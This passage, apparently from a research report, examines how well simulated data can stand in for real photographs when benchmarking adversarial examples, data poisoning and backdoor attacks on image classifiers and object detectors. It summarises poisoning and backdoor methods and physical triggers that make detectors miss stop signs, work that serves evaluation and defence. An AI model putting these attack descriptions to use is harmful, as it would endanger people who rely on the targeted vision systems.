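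This is good evidence that generated pictures can roughly rank ordinary networks, although even for Qwen-Image the ranking is unreliable for networks with similar errors. It is not evidence that networks have the same error rates on real pictures. If every network made three times as many errors on real pictures, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate would be a third of the true rate. The experiment also measured only clean error, so it doesn't show whether generated pictures can rank defences against attacks.

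### When Gaussian data are enough

The overlap results suggest that generated data are a risky substitute for real data, because a flexible classifier can exploit any difference. A simple classifier is less able to do so. According to a theory called Gaussian universality, some simple models have the same error on complicated data as on Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances. (A covariance measures how much two features vary together.)

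Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* why results on simulated data can hold on real data. A network with one hidden layer uses only a few weighted sums of its input, one for each hidden unit. The pixels of an image are far from normally distributed, but a sum of many weakly related pixels, none with a dominant weight, is approximately normal for the same reason that the total of many dice is. The network's error then depends only on the averages and covariances of these sums.

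Goldt and colleagues prove this for images from a single-layer generator. For deeper generators it is a conjecture, which they support with simulations. They trained networks on images from a GAN and a normalizing flow, both trained on CIFAR-10, and their Gaussian formulas correctly predicted how the error changed during training.

In these simulations, a fixed random network assigned each image's label from the random numbers the generator used to make the image, so the labels did not describe what the images showed. This matters because Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* that universality depends on how the labels relate to the structure of the data.

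Pesce and colleagues studied linear models on data made up of several Gaussian clusters, which resemble real image classes more closely than a single Gaussian does. They found that replacing the clusters with one Gaussian doesn't change the model's error if all the clusters have the same covariance, the direction that determines the labels is unrelated to the clusters' positions, and some technical conditions hold.

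They tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They passed the images through a layer of random weights, relabelled them using a random rule, and trained linear models on the result. The models' training and test errors matched the Gaussian predictions.

Without the random layer, the match was only partial. For least-squares regression with almost no penalty on large weights, the theory predicts an average squared error on the training data of

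(α − 1)Δ/α,

where α is the number of training points per dimension, which must be above 1, and Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels. With α = 2 and Δ = 0.3, this is 0.15. The formula holds even when the clusters have different covariances, and it matched the results on unprocessed CIFAR-10 images. The corresponding prediction for test data is αΔ/(α − 1), or 0.6 in this example, and here the real images clearly deviated from the theory. Pesce and colleagues think unequal covariances are the likely reason. Someone who checked only the training error would have wrongly concluded that the photographs behave like Gaussian data.

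Universality can also fail when the labels are related to the clusters, as they usually are in practice. The handwritten sixes, for example, form a cluster and share the label "six". For two round clusters, a formula in the paper gives the size of the effect. With 1.2 training points per dimension, a moderate penalty and no label noise, the test error is about 11% below the single-Gaussian prediction when the labels depend only on the direction that separates the clusters. This figure assumes that each cluster centre is one within-cluster standard deviation from the origin. The effect grows with the square of the alignment between the labels and the separating direction, so at half the alignment it is only about 3%.

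The two-class models in this report are less exposed to this problem because each class has its own Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) supports using such mixtures by showing that they give the right answers in high dimensions for several learning tasks, including some on GAN-generated images.

### Why matching covariances is not enough under attack

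The theorems of Goldt and colleagues and of Pesce and colleagues do not cover adversarial training or poisoning. The exact formulas for adversarial training in the section on Gaussian classes assume Gaussian inputs, so they don't establish whether the same results hold on real data.

With adversarial examples, an attacker can lower every input's score on an already trained linear classifier by the same fixed amount. If the score is normally distributed, the averages and covariances therefore determine the robust error as well as the clean error.

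For other classifiers, universality can fail completely, as Schmidt and colleagues' binary model shows. In the earlier example, each of the 10,000 binary features matches its class 60% of the time, so it has an average of 0.2 in the direction of its class and a standard deviation of about 0.98. Without an attacker, the lowest possible error is far below one in a million, both in this model and in a Gaussian model with the same averages and covariances.

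At ε = 0.2, the attacker in the Gaussian model can make the classes identical by shifting every feature by 0.2, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%. In the binary model, rounding undoes the attack, and the robust error stays far below one in a million. A Gaussian model that predicts clean error perfectly can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of robust error.

The universality theorems do not apply to poisoned data. They assume that every training point is a random draw from the same distribution, but a poisoner chooses points deliberately, often at the edge of the constraint set. In the first section's one-dimensional example, a larger constraint set greatly increased the damage even though the clean data stayed the same, so the clean data's averages and covariances could not have predicted the difference. A simulated poisoning benchmark therefore has to match the real constraint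 set as well as the real data.

### Poisoning results on real photographs

Using real data does not solve the problem by itself. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested published attacks on standard image datasets and found that the attacks' success depended heavily on details of the experiment.

They began with four attacks that make only small changes to training images and keep the labels.

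- **Feature Collision** changes a training image so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target, the image the attacker wants misclassified.
- **Convex Polytope** uses several poisoned images whose representations surround that of the target.
- **Clean Label Backdoor** alters training images with an adversarial attack and then adds a small patch as the trigger.
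- **Hidden Trigger Backdoor** makes the representation of a normal-looking image resemble that of an image with the trigger.

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in a setting close to the original one. They ran 100 trials per attack and chose the trained network, target and poisoned images at random each time. The original experiments had used 10 to 50 trials, often with a single pair of classes. The reproduced attacks had success rates from 69% to 92%.

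They then changed one part of the experiment at a time. When the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped images, which is standard practice, the success rate of Feature Collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. Replacing an old network design with ResNet-18 cut the success rate of Hidden Trigger Backdoor from 69% to 18%. A real attacker who wants to hide a car from a camera can't know exactly how the car will appear in the picture, and Feature Collision worked only 7% of the time when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

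Some of the poisoned images were also much less subtle than the attacks' inventors had claimed. One photograph of a cat became unrecognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255, every attack became less effective.

Experiments with the same poisoning ratio were not comparable either. With 1% of the data poisoned, success rates changed with the size of the training set, and the effect of size differed between attacks. A result for 25 poisoned images among 2,500 may therefore not apply to 500 among 50,000.

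They used these findings to design a common benchmark. In its transfer test, the victim starts with a network trained on other images and trains only a linear classifier on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisoned. The attacker either knows the victim's network or must prepare the attack on a different one. In the full-training test, the victim trains a whole network on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. A dash means no reported result.

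| Attack | Near-original setting | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

(The figure of 2.7 for Hidden Trigger Backdoor seems to be a mistake. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' public leaderboard, its rates on three networks are 0%, 4% and 1%, which average 1.7%.)

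Every column used real photographs, yet the success rate of Feature Collision ranged from 92% to 1.3%. The training method and the attacker's knowledge affected the results at least as much as the realism of the images could have. For some questions, a simulated benchmark with realistic training might be a better guide than real photographs with an unrealistic victim model.

Rankings also changed between datasets. In the transfer test with a known network, Convex Polytope did better than Feature Collision on CIFAR-10, by 33% to 22%, but worse on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, by 14% to 49%.

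Despite these results, poisoning can still be effective. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and every time on TinyImageNet against a network the attacker knew. Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, but in only 8% when the victim used VGG11, an older design. The low success rates show that particular attacks are fragile, but an attacker could design a new one for the victim's actual training method.

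### Backdoors in physical scenes

Schwarzschild and colleagues added their triggers digitally, as the TrojAI organisers did. In the physical world, a trigger is an object that a camera records from different distances and angles and in changing light. This variation is especially important for object detectors, which work on whole scenes.

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with several types of detector in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. According to *BadDet+* (2026), they found that attacks with synthetic triggers work poorly in the physical world, for example on traffic signs. They also developed MORPHING, an attack that does work there. Videos on their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show a physical trigger making a detector miss real stop signs, give-way signs and 80 km/h speed limit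 signs.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports the same weakness in earlier attacks and proposes two fixes. The attacker varies the size of the trigger in the poisoned images, because a trigger looks smaller from further away. The attacker also trains the detector on images with the kind of noise that most disrupts the backdoor, so that the backdoor still works in real conditions. The attack worked on digital images, in a virtual world and in the real world.

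*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) presents about 11,800 labelled images and video frames in which the triggers are everyday objects such as T-shirts and hats. A backdoored detector fails to detect a person near the trigger. The dataset took a lot of time and labour to make, which helps explain why such datasets are rare.

Digital tests can therefore overstate both the danger of an attack and the strength of a defence. An attack's trigger may stop working at a distance, and a defence that looks for coloured polygons may miss a real trigger such as a T-shirt. The basic explanation that a detector can learn to associate a trigger with a wrong output seems to hold for physical triggers too, but physical tests are needed to establish success rates.

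### A driving simulator between digital and physical tests

A driving simulator can show the same object from many positions and still record exactly where everything is. *CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that uses CARLA, an open driving simulator, to generate images for testing adversarial examples rather than poisoning.

The attacker in *CARLA-GeAR* uses an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to cause model errors on any picture that includes it. The tool puts the patch on a billboard or the back of a truck, and the simulator draws it with the right perspective and lighting. According to the project's website, the tool covers four tasks: labelling every pixel, drawing boxes around objects, locating objects in three dimensions with two cameras, and estimating distances with one camera. Researchers can use it to compare several defences on identical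 scenes, which would be very hard on a real road.

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022) also uses CARLA and argues that large datasets of physical attacks would be too expensive to make any other way. In one test, an object detector classified a simulated Tesla Model 3 covered in an adversarial pattern as an orange. This shows that the attack works across changes in viewpoint in the simulator, but it might fail on a real car, where paint, weather and the camera could all weaken the effect.

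To find out whether the simulator ranks defences correctly, researchers would have to print the patches, put them on real billboards and trucks, film them from similar positions, and run the same defences on the real and simulated images. The backdoor attack that worked in both a virtual and a real world is a start, but success with one attack can't show whether a simulator ranks several defences correctly.

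### What is exact and what is realistic in each benchmark

The table orders the benchmarks roughly from those with the most exact answers to those with the most realistic conditions. Researchers know the best possible classifier only in the first few rows, where the inputs are simplest or come from a fitted model. In the later rows, they know what they planted but not how well the best defence could do.

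| Benchmark | What is known exactly | What is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | A perfect classifier and its robust error | The large number of dimensions |
| Two Gaussian classes | The Bayes error and the lowest robust error | Averages and covariances, if fitted to real data |
| Poisoning in one dimension | The Bayes error and the best attack on a classifier with a fixed weight | The loss function and the limits on the poisoner |
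| Faces and digits from fitted mixtures | The best classifier for clean images | The general appearance of the images |
| Images from normalizing flows | The Bayes error | Detailed appearance, except for some fine texture |
| 1,430 simulated datasets | The rule that generated the data, and which points are poisoned | The wide range of class overlap and label noise |
| TrojAI | Which networks have a planted backdoor, and its trigger | The network designs and, in the early rounds, the street backgrounds |
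| Text written by language models | Which prompt or attack produced each text | The language and the models under test |
| *CARLA-GeAR* | The position of every object and patch | Perspective, and where an attacker could put a patch |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark | Which images are poisoned, and how | The photographs and the training methods |
| Physical backdoor tests | Which object is the trigger | Cameras, distance, lighting and the trigger itself |
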